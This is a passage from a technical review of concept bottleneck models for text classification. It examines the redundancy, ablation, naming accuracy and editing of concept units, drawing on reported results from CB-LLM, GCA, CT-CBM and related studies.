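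They scored each name against each photograph by comparing the embeddings of the two, much as CB-LLM compares a concept's name with a text. They then trained a concept layer to predict these scores and a linear final layer to predict the class. With a linear concept layer, the models were more than 85% accurate even when the names were random strings or Roman law terms, and replacing the relevant concepts with random strings made almost no difference.

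The explanation is similar to the one for random units. If *W_c* holds the weights of the concept layer and *W_f* those of the final layer, the model computes

$$W_f(W_c z)=(W_fW_c)z$$

Two linear layers in a row are equivalent to a single linear layer, so the model is an ordinary linear classifier on the embedding. A short concept list can still restrict this classifier, because the combined layer can't use more independent directions than there are concepts. Tapli and colleagues' conclusion that the concept layer is mathematically redundant is therefore too strong for short lists. But a four-topic task needs so few directions that even a list of several dozen concepts may not restrict the classifier much.

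The proposed remedy is to put a hidden layer with a ReLU before the concept units. With this layer, accuracy on ImageNet100 dropped from 85.5% with relevant concepts to about 60% with random strings, and the random-string results varied much more between training runs. The ReLU made accuracy more sensitive to the choice of concepts, but the model can still get most of its accuracy from meaningless ones, since guessing would give only 1%.

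Tapli and colleagues also propose a check that requires no training. They take the 100 names with the highest scores for a photograph and use entropy to measure how evenly those scores are spread. On a scale where 100 means perfectly even, the results for ImageNet100 are about 96 for random strings, 90 for Roman law terms and 39 for relevant concepts. The check is less decisive for the birds, where people had chosen the concepts, with 89 for Roman law terms and 74 for the real attributes.

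The nonsense test would be easy to run on text. CB-LLM's raw scores are dot products with a text's embedding, so a linear final layer fitted directly to them would also be a linear classifier on that embedding. If 216 random strings gave nearly the same accuracy on AG News as the 216 real concepts, that accuracy would not be evidence that the names matter.

### Redundancy and ablation on AG News

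The most direct evidence from trained text models comes from Ranjbar and colleagues, who compared several concept layers on AG News. One was GCA, which uses class labels and extra penalties to learn unnamed units at several layers of RoBERTa. Another was an adapter with the same kind of modules but no penalties, trained only to predict the topic. Comparing the two helps separate the effect of the penalties from that of the architecture.

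The comparison also included CB-LLM and HI-Concept, a method from *Explaining Language Models' Predictions with High-Impact Concepts* (2023). HI-Concept looks for features in a language model's hidden activations and favours those that change the prediction when turned off.

The following table gives each model's redundancy, ablation gap, top-ten mass and random drop. Top-ten mass is the share of the layer's total activation, ignoring signs, that belongs to the ten most active units, so a value close to 1 means that a few units hold nearly all the activation. Random drop is the fall in the predicted topic's probability after random removal.

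| Model | Accuracy | Redundancy | Top-ten mass | Random drop | Ablation gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter trained on the task alone | 94.1% | 0.453 | 0.103 | 0.001 | 0.049 |
| GCA, trained end to end | 94.4% | 0.204 | 0.499 | 0.001 | 0.395 |
| GCA on a frozen, fine-tuned RoBERTa | 95.1% | 0.178 | 0.460 | 0.001 | 0.426 |
| CB-LLM | 94.5% | 0.275 | 0.321 | 0.004 | 0.309 |
| HI-Concept | 94.7% | 0.671 | 0.998 | 0.027 | 0.830 |

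The CB-LLM row comes from a single retrained model, so it doesn't show how much the values vary between runs. The adapter and GCA figures are averages over five runs.

All five models have accuracies within about one percentage point of each other, but they depend on their units in very different ways. The adapter is the closest real case to the fifty identical units. Its units are strongly correlated, its activation is spread widely across them, and removing the strongest contributors lowers the probability by only 0.05. In GCA, the same kind of removal lowers it by about 0.40.

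The end-to-end GCA has 672 units, 56 at each of 12 layers. If the adapter has the same number and its redundancy is measured over all pairs of units, its effective number of directions is at most 4.8 when every unit is on the same scale. The limit for GCA is 23. The adapter's limit is close to the number of topics, which suggests that training on the topics alone did little to make the units encode other distinctions.

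The adapter is evidence of collapse in a text classifier, but its units have no names. It shows what can happen in a concept layer when nothing in training keeps the units distinct. A layer with named concepts wouldn't necessarily end up the same way.

HI-Concept has by far the highest redundancy in the table, at 0.671. At that level, the effective number of units is at most 2.2, however many units the layer has. Although the units are highly correlated, the prediction depends on only a few of them. The top ten hold 99.8% of the activation, and removing the strongest contributors lowers the probability by about 0.86.

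These facts are compatible because correlation does not depend on scale. A unit that varies between 0 and 0.001 can be perfectly correlated with one that varies between 0 and 1. The first unit raises the redundancy as much as any other unit, but with ordinary weights it has almost no effect on the prediction.

A small layer is unlikely to explain the HI-Concept result, although a layer with only a dozen units would also have a high top-ten mass, whatever its weights were. If the program had removed most of the layer, random removal would have lowered the probability nearly as much as targeted removal did, but it lowered it by only 0.027. The gap between targeted and random removal is less surprising given that HI-Concept is designed to find features with a large effect on the prediction.

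CB-LLM falls between these cases. Its redundancy is 0.275, well below the 0.43 of the idealised ACC labels. Independent noise in the trained units could explain the difference if it made up about 36% of each unit's variance, because it would shrink every correlation by the same proportion.

The CB-LLM's redundancy of 0.275 is lower than the adapter's 0.453, even though the adapter was trained without concept scores. Strong correlation therefore doesn't require ACC. The comparison doesn't include a CB-LLM trained without ACC, so it can't show how much of the 0.275 comes from ACC.

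The ablation gap of 0.309 is fairly strong evidence that CB-LLM does not spread every decision evenly over its concepts. Its strongest contributors matter much more than randomly chosen units. But removing several units at once can't show whether any single unit matters much, because they may all duplicate each other.

### A different pattern with 28 emotions

Correlated units and small ablation effects occur together on AG News but not on GoEmotions, which has 28 emotion labels.

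| Model | Redundancy | Top-ten mass | Ablation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter trained on the task alone | 0.244 | 0.067 | 0.368 |
| GCA, trained end to end | 0.178 | 0.133 | 0.282 |
| GCA on a frozen, fine-tuned RoBERTa | 0.130 | 0.297 | 0.464 |
| GCA on a frozen RoBERTa without fine-tuning | 0.151 | 0.176 | 0.309 |
| Single concept layer, with penalties | 0.204 | 0.620 | 0.395 |
| Single concept layer, task alone | 0.252 | 0.397 | 0.479 |

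As on AG News, the adapter has more redundancy than the end-to-end GCA and spreads its activation more widely. But here its ablation gap is larger, at 0.368 against 0.282. Top-ten mass measures only activation, while the prediction also depends on the weights, so a few units with modest activations and large weights can strongly affect it.

The number of labels may explain part of the contrast between the datasets. Separating 28 emotions takes more directions than separating four topics, so fewer units can replace each other. The adapter's redundancy is consistent with this, since 0.244 across 672 units allows an effective number of up to 16, compared with 4.8 on AG News. But two datasets are too few to establish a rule, and the number of labels doesn't explain why the adapter's gap is larger than GCA's. GCA may start with lower probabilities for the correct emotions, which would leave them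 less room to fall.

Removing the five units in GCA that contributed most to an emotion lowered its probability by 0.20, and removing the top twenty lowered it by 0.35. Removing twenty units at random lowered it by only 0.002. The top five therefore account for more than half of the 0.35 drop, but a list of only those five would leave out much of the evidence.

Single predictions vary widely around these averages. For a comment whose writer laughed and said they loved someone's last name, removing the strongest units for amusement lowered the probability of amusement from 0.87 to 0.11. For a comment that called something intriguing but scary, removing the strongest units for fear lowered the probability of fear only from 0.87 to 0.58, so fear was still more likely than not.

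Ranjbar and colleagues also varied the strength of GCA's penalties. As they raised it from zero to one and a half times the chosen setting, redundancy fell steadily from 0.248 to 0.189. The ablation gap fell from 0.330 to 0.291 at half the chosen setting and then hardly changed. So in this model, making the units less correlated did not make the prediction depend more on the strongest ones.

The effects of the individual penalties partly overlapped. Turning off the correlation penalty raised redundancy only from 0.208 to 0.220. Turning off the penalty on large activations raised it more, to 0.228, and also reduced the top-ten mass from 0.130 to 0.076 and increased the ablation gap from 0.287 to 0.324.

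GCA's other two tasks show that low correlation doesn't determine how widely the activation is spread. In the toxic comment model, which had a redundancy of only 0.054, the top ten units held 96% of the activation. Removing the strongest contributors lowered the probability of toxicity by 0.347, compared with 0.003 for random removal.

The Qwen model that predicts missing verbs also had low redundancy, at 0.103, but spread its activation much more widely. On average, 546 of its 768 units were active above a threshold of 0.1, and the top ten held only 17% of the activation. Targeted removal still lowered the probability of the correct verb by 0.316 and changed the model's prediction in 36% of cases, compared with 0.004 and 3% for random removal. For this model, Ranjbar and colleagues also measured the change in the logit, because probabilities flatten near 0 and 1. The logit fell by 5.40 after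 targeted removal and by 0.16 after random removal.

These seem to be the only direct measurements of collapse in text models with concept layers so far. *Explaining Language Models' Predictions with High-Impact Concepts* reports that in the language models BERT and T5, turning off a concept found by earlier methods often had little or no effect on the prediction. This could be a sign of collective use, with other features supplying the same information. But the earlier methods looked for concepts in the hidden activations without requiring the classifier to use them, so many of those concepts may have been irrelevant to its predictions.

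### How many concepts a task needs

Another way to look for redundancy is to find how few concepts can replace a large collection. *ANYBOTTLE* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) starts with thousands of unnamed features that a sparse autoencoder found in a language model's embeddings. It then builds a small concept layer by adding one feature at a time to imitate a "teacher", a classifier that doesn't use concepts.

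In each round, a program finds the weighted sum of the selected features that comes closest to the teacher's outputs. The part it can't reproduce is the residual, *R*. It then scores a candidate feature with activations *c_j* over all the texts by

$$s_j=\frac{\lVert c_j^{\top}R\rVert}{\lVert c_j\rVert}$$

A high score means that the feature varies with the part of the teacher's outputs that the selected features do not yet explain. An exact copy of a selected feature scores zero because the least-squares fit has already removed everything the copy could explain. The method therefore avoids duplicates without an explicit penalty on correlation.

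After the features are selected, training repeatedly hides all but the first few, and the number kept is drawn at random each time. The finished model can then make predictions from any number of features, taken in the order they were selected. Stammer and colleagues counted how many features the model needs to reach 90% and 95% of the accuracy it has with all of them.

The experiments used two text datasets, AG News and PubMed-20k. PubMed-20k labels each sentence of a medical abstract by one of five roles, such as methods or results. The two teachers were a small network trained on the task and a version of the Gemma language model that answered without training on the task. The figures are averages over three runs.

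| Dataset and teacher | Features selected | Needed for 90% | Needed for 95% | Accuracy | Accuracy with the full collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, trained | 94 | 63 | 64 | 90.4% | 90.4% (31,477 features) |
| AG News, untrained | 30 | 27 | 30 | 70.5% | 88.3% (9,710 features) |
| PubMed-20k, trained | 100 | 47 | 62 | 76.0% | 73.6% (25,893 features) |
| PubMed-20k, untrained | 23 | 20 | 23 | 43.8% | 70.9% (7,853 features) |

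With the trained teacher on AG News, 94 features did as well as 31,477. On PubMed-20k, 100 features did slightly better than 25,893. Nearly all the features were therefore unnecessary for these tasks, because they either duplicated others or were unrelated to the classes.

The selected features were much less dispensable. The model needed 63 of the 94 to reach 90% of its own accuracy on AG News, which means classifying about 81% of articles correctly. One more feature raised this to 95%, or about 86% of articles. This jump may mean that two topics were hard to tell apart until a late feature separated them.

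CT-CBM reached 90.6% on AG News with only 12 concepts, so 63 is not the minimum for the task. CT-CBM's concepts are clusters of related topics, while a sparse autoencoder often finds much narrower features, so it may need more of them to cover the same articles. The 63 features are also counted across the whole dataset, and a single sports article might need only two or three of them.

The counts for the untrained teacher are smaller mainly because the selection copied a poor classifier. The resulting models were less accurate than a linear classifier on the full collection, by 18 percentage points on AG News and 27 on PubMed-20k. Stammer and colleagues report that they used AI tools to write code for the method and the comparison models and did not systematically test all of it, so the exact counts need independent confirmation.

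## Whether a unit means what its name says

Ablation can show that a prediction depends on the unit called "overpriced", but not that the unit detects high prices. Four tests help determine whether a unit detects what it is named for, and a unit can pass some and fail others.

- Agreement: people read the texts that activate the unit most and judge whether they fit its name.
- Detection: researchers compare the unit's activations with independent labels for its concept.
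- Selectivity: the activation should stay the same when the concept stays the same and something else changes, such as the reviewer's overall opinion.
- Control: changing the unit should change only its own concept in what the model does next.

Suppose 120 of 1,000 reviews complain about the price, and 100 of those 120 are negative overall. The table uses invented numbers to compare a unit that detects price complaints with one that mixes price and general sentiment.

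| Reviews | Number | Price unit | Mixed unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative, complain about the price | 100 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Positive, complain about the price | 20 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Negative, no complaint about the price | 400 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Positive, no complaint about the price | 480 | 0 | 0 |

The mixed unit easily passes the agreement test because its top five texts all complain about the price. But all five are also negative reviews, so the name "negative review" would fit them just as well. To decide between the two names, a rater would need texts that fit only one of them, such as a happy review that mentions a steep bill or an angry one about rude staff. Those texts never reach the top five because the unit is most active on negative reviews that complain about the price.

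Detection hardly reveals the problem either. With a cutoff of 0.5, the mixed unit flags 100 reviews, all correctly, and misses 20, for an F1 of 0.91. The problem is visible in the unit's selectivity. Among reviews that don't complain about the price, its activation is 0.3 for negative reviews and 0 for positive ones, and the 400 negative ones produce 57% of its total activation. The unit therefore fails the control test too, because setting "overpriced" to zero in a review about rude staff would change the evidence for the class even though the review doesn't complain about the price.

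### Crowd ratings of CB-LLM

Sun and colleagues asked Amazon Mechanical Turk workers whether units in CB-LLM matched their names. Each worker saw a concept's name and the five texts that most activated its unit, then rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that the name matched the texts. The average rating was 4.12 for CB-LLM with ACC and 2.75 for a baseline.

| Dataset | CB-LLM with ACC | Baseline |
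|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 3.47 | 3.47 |
| Yelp | 4.33 | 2.67 |
| AG News | 4.53 | 2.73 |
| DBpedia | 4.13 | 2.13 |

The sample was small, with five concepts per dataset and three workers per question, which makes 60 ratings per model. The concepts were the five with the highest activations in each dataset, chosen because the model was most confident about them. They make up 20 of the 1,148 concepts in the four models, and the rest could easily be worse.

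The baseline is also unclear. The main text says it was the model trained on Llama 3's concept labels, but the appendix describes a random baseline, in which workers saw randomly chosen texts under each name. If the appendix is right, 2.75 is the score for names unrelated to their texts, and CB-LLM's 4.12 is a clear improvement. But the tie on SST2 would then mean that the names of CB-LLM's most active units fit those units' top film reviews no better than randomly chosen reviews.

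In a second task, workers compared two explanations of the same prediction, one from CB-LLM and one from a baseline, each listing five concepts. The task used five random texts per dataset, again with three workers each, and Sun and colleagues removed answers in which a worker's preference contradicted that worker's own ratings. According to the appendix, the baseline's concepts were drawn at random from the same concept list. A sample question is consistent with this, since one of its explanations for a negative prediction includes "Excellent odor removal" and "Competitive interest rates". About half of the judgements favoured CB-LLM and a little under 30% favoured the baseline, which is a small lead over such a weak baseline.

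This second task measures whether an explanation sounds reasonable for the text. A worker can't tell whether the model used the concepts, or whether "rude staff" is in the list because the review mentions the staff or because the review is negative.

### What the top texts leave open

Sun and colleagues also published the top five texts for three units per dataset, which illustrate the limits of the agreement test. For the unit named "good breakfast options", all five Yelp reviews praise breakfast. The name fits these reviews, but they don't show how the unit would respond to a terrible breakfast or an excellent dinner.

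On AG News, the top texts for the unit named "human rights violations and advocacy" are all about lawyers, trials or detention. One reports that a white supremacist was held for allegedly breaking his parole, which has little to do with human rights. "Court cases" would be at least as good a name for the unit. On DBpedia, the top five texts for the unit named "words related to ship, car, train" are all about ships, four of them warships. The unit may respond to cars and trains as strongly as it does to ships, or hardly at all.

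These five examples are weak evidence at best for the unit's name, because many other names would fit them too. A more informative display would sample texts from the whole range of activations and include some that contain the concept but belong to another class.

### Names written to fit the evidence

The agreement test is easier to pass when a unit is learned first and named later. CB-LLM names its units before training, so the texts that activate a unit most strongly may not match its name. GCA names its units from the texts and phrases that activate them, so a name that competently summarizes those texts will almost certainly fit them.

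Ranjbar and colleagues audited the names separately because plausible names can mislead. GCA's activations can be positive or negative, and a negative activation with a negative weight also supports a class. The language models therefore propose each name for a particular end of a unit's range, and one unit can need two names.

The audit sampled 100 units per task and checked in three independent passes whether the collected evidence supported each unit's name. Because it sampled units instead of picking the most active ones, its results represent the layer more fairly than CB-LLM's ratings do. The three passes also make it possible to measure how often the judgements agree.

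The audit still tests only whether a name summarises the evidence in its packet. If every text in the packet for "profits and oil prices" is a business article, the name can pass even if the unit responds to business news in general. A test on texts not used to choose the name would be harder to pass. For instance, someone who has seen only the name could be asked to predict which of several new articles activate the unit most.

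### Detection on labelled texts

Bhan and colleagues tested detection directly in CT-CBM, C3M and CB-LLM by measuring how well each model's units matched yes-or-no concept labels on held-out texts. They used contract clauses (Ledgar), medical abstracts and film synopses as well as the news and encyclopedia datasets. The following F1 scores, in percent, are for models built on BERT.

| Dataset | C3M | CB-LLM | CT-CBM | Concepts in C3M and CB-LLM | Concepts in CT-CBM |
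|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 68.8 | 56.0 | 74.5 | 41 | 12 |
| DBpedia | 79.5 | 56.0 | 92.9 | 63 | 18 |
| Ledgar | 64.7 | 47.7 | 80.2 | 78 | 13 |
| Medical abstracts | 53.5 | 29.2 | 62.3 | 57 | 15 |
| Film synopses | 68.7 | 29.8 | 84.5 | 68 | 14 |

With DeBERTa, a larger backbone, CT-CBM scored between 76.5 and 99.3, and the order of the three methods was the same on every dataset.

The results are good evidence that accurate classification doesn't require accurate concept units. Of the three BERT models on the medical abstracts, CB-LLM had the highest task accuracy (57.9%, against 56.7% for both of the others) but by far the lowest concept score. It also had the highest task accuracy (97.2%) and the lowest concept score (63.4) with DeBERTa on the contract clauses.

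These scores are weaker evidence about which method gives units the right meaning. Gemma-2-9B wrote the concept labels, so the scores measure agreement with a small language model. C3M and CT-CBM also learned from labels of this kind, whereas CB-LLM normally learns from embedding scores. Bhan and colleagues had to convert CB-LLM's numerical outputs into yes-or-no answers before comparing them, and that mismatch probably accounts for some of its lower score.

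CT-CBM has an advantage of another kind, because it chooses which concepts to keep. Its F1 is an average over 12 to 18 concepts that it selected partly for being easy to detect, while the other two had to detect everything on the list. Common concepts also get a higher F1 for free. If a share *p* of the texts contains a concept, a unit that always answers "yes" has a precision of *p* and finds every case, so

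$$F_1=\frac{2p}{1+p}$$

That is 0.67 for a concept that appears in half of the texts but only 0.18 for one that appears in a tenth. CT-CBM's selection rule favours common concepts, which could explain part of its lead.

When Bhan and colleagues selected concepts without the rating for detectability, the F1 fell from 84.5 to 76.4 on the film synopses, but only by about two points on AG News and DBpedia. They also found that concepts chosen at random were harder to detect than those chosen for their importance to the classifier.

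The labels mattered even more. When both methods used CT-CBM's own clustered concepts, C3M was slightly ahead on AG News (54.8 against 52.1), although it had 100 concepts to detect and CT-CBM had 12. CT-CBM stayed ahead on DBpedia (81.1 against 52.0) and on the film synopses (50.4 against 45.3). When CT-CBM could choose from both sets of labels, it scored 80.8 on AG News. With the same backbone and 12 concepts each time, CT-CBM's score on AG News thus ranged from 52.1 to 80.8, depending on which concepts were available and how Gemma had labelled them. A single detection score is weak evidence about a method unless the concepts and labels are held fixed.

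A unit can score highly and still respond to things other than its named concept, as when image models with perfect concept accuracy reacted to unrelated parts of a picture. Two edited news articles from Bhan and colleagues raise the same concern for text. In one, changing the word "stock" to "man" flipped a CT-CBM prediction from business to sport, and the concept behind the prediction changed from "Financial terms related to money" to "Acronyms/initials". In the other, replacing "Pfizer" with "NVIDIA" and "Celebrex" with "AI" changed the predicted topic to science and technology and activated "Security and identification methods". Neither new concept describes the edit. Bhan and colleagues reasonably present such cases as a way to diagnose a misunderstood concept. The examples show that units can respond to the wrong thing, but because a program searched for edits that would flip the prediction,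 they don't show how often this happens in ordinary articles.

### Purity and class indicators

Ranjbar and colleagues also report concept-label purity on AG News, which measures how closely units align with single classes. A common way to compute purity is to find the share of the texts activating a unit that belong to the most frequent class among them. By that definition, a unit active only in sports articles has a purity of 1, and one equally active in all four topics has 0.25.

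CB-LLM had the highest purity, at 0.820 from a single retrained model. The end-to-end GCA had 0.510, the adapter trained on the task alone had 0.470, and HI-Concept had 0.427. The version of GCA built on a frozen, fine-tuned RoBERTa had the lowest purity, at 0.385, but it was also the most accurate model in the comparison and had the least redundancy.

For some concepts, a unit can have high purity whether or not it means what its name says. An accurate unit for "team rankings and standings" should have high purity because it will be active almost entirely in sports articles. But a unit that ignores rankings and simply detects sports articles has a purity of 1.

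For concepts that occur in several topics, very high purity is evidence that a unit does not mean what its name says. One of CB-LLM's hand-written business concepts is "the numerical amount of dollars". Suppose dollar amounts appear in 60% of business articles, 20% of science and technology articles, 10% of world news and 5% of sports articles, with equally many articles per topic. A perfect detector would have a purity of 60/95, or 0.63, because it would also correctly respond to a footballer's salary and the price of a phone. ACC sets the concept's score to zero in both cases. A unit that matched the corrected scores perfectly would have a purity of 1 but miss more than a third of the articles with dollar amounts.

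CB-LLM's 0.820 is therefore roughly what ACC should produce, whether or not the names are accurate. Low purity doesn't show that a name is accurate either, since a unit that responds to nothing in particular would also score near 0.25. Purity would be more useful if compared with the purity of the human labels for the same concept, because a unit far above that value has probably learned the class.

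### A controlled study of selectivity and control

Ordinary reviews make selectivity hard to test, because few of them criticize the price and praise everything else. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (*From Isolation to Entanglement*, 2025) avoided this problem by generating their own sentences. They tested methods for finding features in an already trained language model rather than CBMs, but they measured detection, selectivity and control for the same features.

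A program assembled the sentences from grammar rules, so the correct labels were known in advance. Every sentence has a voice (active or passive), a tense (present or past), a sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and a domain (science, news, fantasy or other). For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present, positive and about science. The training set had 382,459 sentences and the test set had 1,007.

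The team could also set how strongly two values were correlated in the training data by including more sentences that combined them. In the main experiment, they varied the correlation between the science domain and positive sentiment from 0 to 1. They kept the concepts uncorrelated in the test sentences, so that testing would reveal a feature that failed to separate science from positive sentiment.

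The language models were Pythia-70M and the larger Gemma-2-2B, both left unchanged. Several types of sparse autoencoder extracted features without using labels, while linear probes learned each concept value from its labels, much as a concept unit does.

Mueller and colleagues measured detection by taking the feature that correlated most with each concept value and averaging those correlations. The probes' scores were steady up to a correlation of 0.5 in the training data and then declined, but they were the highest by a wide margin until about 0.9. The scores of one type of autoencoder, trained on the differences between pairs of sentences, stayed steady even at a correlation of 1.

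Most autoencoder features also looked selective, in that they helped to predict only one concept. Each concept was usually spread over many features, and it typically took about ten of them to predict a concept nearly as well as possible. Changing a feature should therefore have affected its own concept or had little effect.

Mueller and colleagues tested that by steering. They set a concept's best feature to five times its highest activation in the training data and let the language model continue its computation. Probes on the last layer then measured how much the evidence for every concept value had changed. If Δ*_ij* is the change in value *j* after steering the feature for value *i*, the selectivity of that feature is

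$$S_i=\frac{|\Delta_{ii}|}{\sum_{j}|\Delta_{ij}|}$$

The sum covers the values of the other three concepts. Changes within the same concept don't count against a feature, because more positive sentiment necessarily means less negative sentiment.

Steering usually changed the intended concept, but it also changed others. Average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84 across the autoencoders and language models. For a sentiment feature, selectivity compares the change in the intended value with the summed changes in eight values of other concepts. A score of 0.25 therefore means that each of the eight moves on average half as much as the intended value, and a score of 0.84 means that each moves about 15% as much. The most selective single features reached 1.29, so some concepts were much easier to change separately than others.

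Correlated training data doesn't seem to be the main reason features affect unrelated concepts, since they did so even when the data was nearly balanced. When the correlation between science and positive sentiment rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the average selectivity of one type of autoencoder fell from 0.84 to 0.53 on Pythia but rose from 0.45 to 0.67 on Gemma.

Interactions between features don't explain the side effects either. Steering two features at once had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects (*R*² of at least 0.98 in every case), so the side effects came from each feature on its own. Two features that don't interact can still push the same third concept, so a lack of interactions doesn't prove that they are independent.

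The team also tried choosing the features by their estimated effect on the output instead of by their correlation with the labels. This made the intended changes larger but slightly reduced selectivity.

The size of these effects warrants caution because the study used short, formulaic sentences and only four concepts. Five times the highest activation is also far outside the range the language model normally produces, and probes trained on ordinary activations may misread such extreme ones. The results also don't show how often ordinary steering goes wrong.

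Good results on detection and selectivity don't guarantee control, even with exact labels and balanced test data. The problem would take a different form in a concept bottleneck model. Changing one concept unit doesn't affect the other units in the layer, because they don't feed into each other, so any side effect has to come from extra information in the changed unit, such as the general sentiment mixed into the "overpriced" unit.

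## What happens when a person edits one concept

A person who sets "overpriced" to zero wants to know what the model would predict if the reviewer hadn't complained about the price. The new prediction answers that question only if three conditions hold. The unit must represent price complaints and nothing else. The other activations must already be right, because the edit doesn't change them. The final layer must have been trained on texts with similar combinations of activations, since otherwise its response to the edited combination is close to a guess.

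Leakage can make even a correct edit harmful. In the earlier example of a leaky unit, an activation of 0.6 for "overpriced" marked a positive review, while 0.9 marked a negative one. Suppose a person agrees that a happy reviewer found the meal overpriced and sets the unit to 1 to confirm it. The model's predicted probability that the review is positive then falls from 0.95 to 0.007.

The person also has to choose a number, and many units have no fixed scale on which 0 means "absent" and 1 means "present". Koh and colleagues set each unit to the 5th percentile of its training-set activations for an absent concept and the 95th for a present one. This rule can fail for rare concepts. If only 3% of reviews mention noise, the 95th percentile of even a perfect noise unit comes from a review that doesn't mention it. A person trying to mark noise as present would then set the unit to a value that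 means it is absent.

### Correcting "overpriced" among correlated units

A person who reads the review of the forty-dollar ribs might decide that a plate big enough for two meals isn't overpriced. In the original review model, setting "overpriced" to 0 raises the probability of a positive review from 0.35 to 0.77. A second version of the model adds three correlated units, "poor value", "excessive fees" and "not worth the money", each with the same activation as "overpriced", 0.9. Its final layer divides the old weight of −2.0 equally among the four units.

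| Edit | Contribution of the four price units | Sum of all contributions | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.80 | −0.60 | 0.35 |
| "Overpriced" set to 0 | −1.35 | −0.15 | 0.46 |
| All four set to 0 | 0 | +1.20 | 0.77 |

The correction is right, but the model still classifies the review as negative because the other three units still contain the same mistake. The edited activations also contradict each other, since they describe a meal that is poor value but not overpriced. If the four units always agreed in training, the final layer was never trained on such a combination, so the training data didn't determine how it should respond.

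Models that are equally accurate on unedited reviews can therefore respond very differently to the same edit. The three earlier models with two identical units, "overpriced" and "poor value", agree on every unedited review, but they differ when one unit is changed from 0.9 to 0. With weights of −1 and −1, changing either unit raises the sum by 0.9. With −2 and 0, changing "overpriced" raises it by 1.8 and changing "poor value" has no effect. With −5 and +3, changing "overpriced" raises it by 4.5, but changing "poor value" lowers it by 2.7, so withdrawing that complaint makes the review look worse. No accuracy test on ordinary reviews would reveal this.

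### Correct and random edits in C3M

Tan and colleagues tested interventions on the CEBaB restaurant reviews, which they had enlarged with ChatGPT's labels. They edited up to ten concepts per review in models built on BERT and GPT-2. Each edit set a concept's activation to the 5th percentile for "negative", the 50th for "unknown" or the 95th for "positive". They compared edits to the correct value, which they call oracle interventions, with edits to a random value, which imitate a mistaken expert.

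Accuracy on the star ratings rose substantially as Tan and colleagues corrected more concepts, and fell as they made more random edits. MixUp, which blends training examples, reduced the damage from random edits, and two wrong edits lowered accuracy only marginally. The LSTM and RoBERTa models behaved similarly. Tan and colleagues plot these results without giving exact values, which they report only for the unedited models. Of those, the BERT version classified 70.6% of reviews and 94.4% of concept values correctly, and the GPT-2 version 65.5% and 93.6%.

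This is good evidence that the final layer responds sensibly when someone corrects much of the concept layer. It is weaker evidence about correcting a single concept among correlated ones, because the gain came from adding successive corrections to the same review. Some of the gain may also have come from giving the final layer cleaner inputs rather than from fixing mistakes. With 94.4% of values right, ten concepts contain about 0.6 errors per review, so most oracle edits replaced an activation that already pointed to the right answer with a standard one.

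Using a concept's median activation to represent "unknown" can wrongly add favourable evidence. If most reviewers praise the food, for example, the median activation for food comes from a review that praises it.

### Removing "overpriced" from CB-LLM

Sun and colleagues removed one concept from a whole model instead of correcting it in single reviews. They chose "overpriced" in the Yelp model because price standards differ between people and places, and a user might prefer predictions based on product quality. In their example, a review praises the lobster tails but complains about the price. The model first classified it as negative. After they removed "overpriced", the concepts "Amazing flavors" and "Generous portion sizes" contributed the most, and the prediction became positive.

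Removing the concept "overpriced" turned 2,726 test predictions from negative to positive. Sun and colleagues then checked these reviews with a separate language model that classifies whether one text implies another. It classified 2,162 of them, or 79%, as strongly implying "overpriced". The researchers conclude that the concept was the reason for most of the original negative predictions.

The number of changed predictions shows that the model relied on this unit. But a unit that detects general dissatisfaction could be named "overpriced" and change as many predictions if the final layer gave it a large weight. The claim that the unit detects prices depends on the 79% figure, which is hard to interpret without a comparison.

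The 79% can be compared with how often the concept occurs among all the reviews that the model classified as negative. If the separate model finds "overpriced" in 30% of them, the changed reviews contain it 2.6 times as often, which would be strong support. If it finds the concept in 75% of them, the 79% provides almost no support. The higher rate is plausible because the separate model may readily label an angry review as "overpriced".

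Even this comparison could make the unit look better than it is. Removing one concept changes a prediction only if the remaining evidence favours the other class, so the changed reviews are mostly mixed ones, such as "delicious but expensive". A furious review that lists five complaints may stay negative when any one of them is removed. The fairest baseline would therefore be other negative reviews that the model had classified with similar confidence.

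A second control is to remove another negative unit that contributes about as much, such as one for rude staff. If the units are distinct, this should mostly change predictions for reviews that complain about the staff. If it changes predictions for many of the same reviews as before, and the separate model again finds "overpriced" in about 79% of them, then the two names describe the same evidence. The two units should contribute about equally because removing a unit with a weight of zero would change nothing, even if it detected exactly the same reviews.

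Sun and colleagues report neither control in the main text. The other 564 changed reviews would also be worth reading, because either the separate model failed to detect a price complaint in them or the "overpriced" concept reflected something else negative about the restaurant.

The model was 98.1% accurate before the removal, so most of the 2,726 reviewers had probably given a low rating, and the new predictions disagree with them. This is reasonable if the user wants to disregard prices, but unlike a usual correction, the removal doesn't fix a misreading.

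### Editing many units at once

If many units share the evidence, an edit can cover all of them. Ranjbar and colleagues did this with GCA's model for toxic comments, which tended to react to mentions of identity groups. They froze the trained model and learned one multiplier, or gate, for each unit and label. These gates are separate from the ones inside GCA's modules. With *c* as the activations after the model has combined its layers, the new score for label *k* is

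$$o_k=\sum_j g_{kj}\,w_{kj}\,c_{kj}+b_k+\Delta b_k$$

A gate of 1 leaves a unit's contribution unchanged and a gate of 0 removes it. Training started the gates near 1 and penalised large departures from that value, while Δ*b_k* made a small correction to the constant. The objective favoured gates that kept the original predictions, reduced false alarms on comments that mention an identity, and made the score change less when a program swapped one identity term for another. Nobody chose which units to edit, and the procedure did not use the units' names.

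| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mean change in logit after an identity swap | 0.448 | 0.236 |
| 90th percentile of that change | 1.096 | 0.587 |
| F1 on the main toxicity label | 0.708 | 0.698 |
| Toxic comments without an identity term ranked above harmless ones with one (AUC) | 0.905 | 0.934 |
| Toxic comments with an identity term ranked above harmless ones without one (AUC) | 0.970 | 0.951 |

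For a comment with a toxicity probability of 0.50, a logit change of 0.448 moves the probability to 0.61, and one of 0.236 moves it to 0.56. The gates thus nearly halved the sensitivity, while F1 fell by one point. In the last two rows, harmless comments that mention an identity rank lower with the gates, but so do toxic ones, so the gates seem to have reduced the sensitivity by lowering the score for identity mentions in general. One measure of calibration error also rose, from 0.279 to 0.315.

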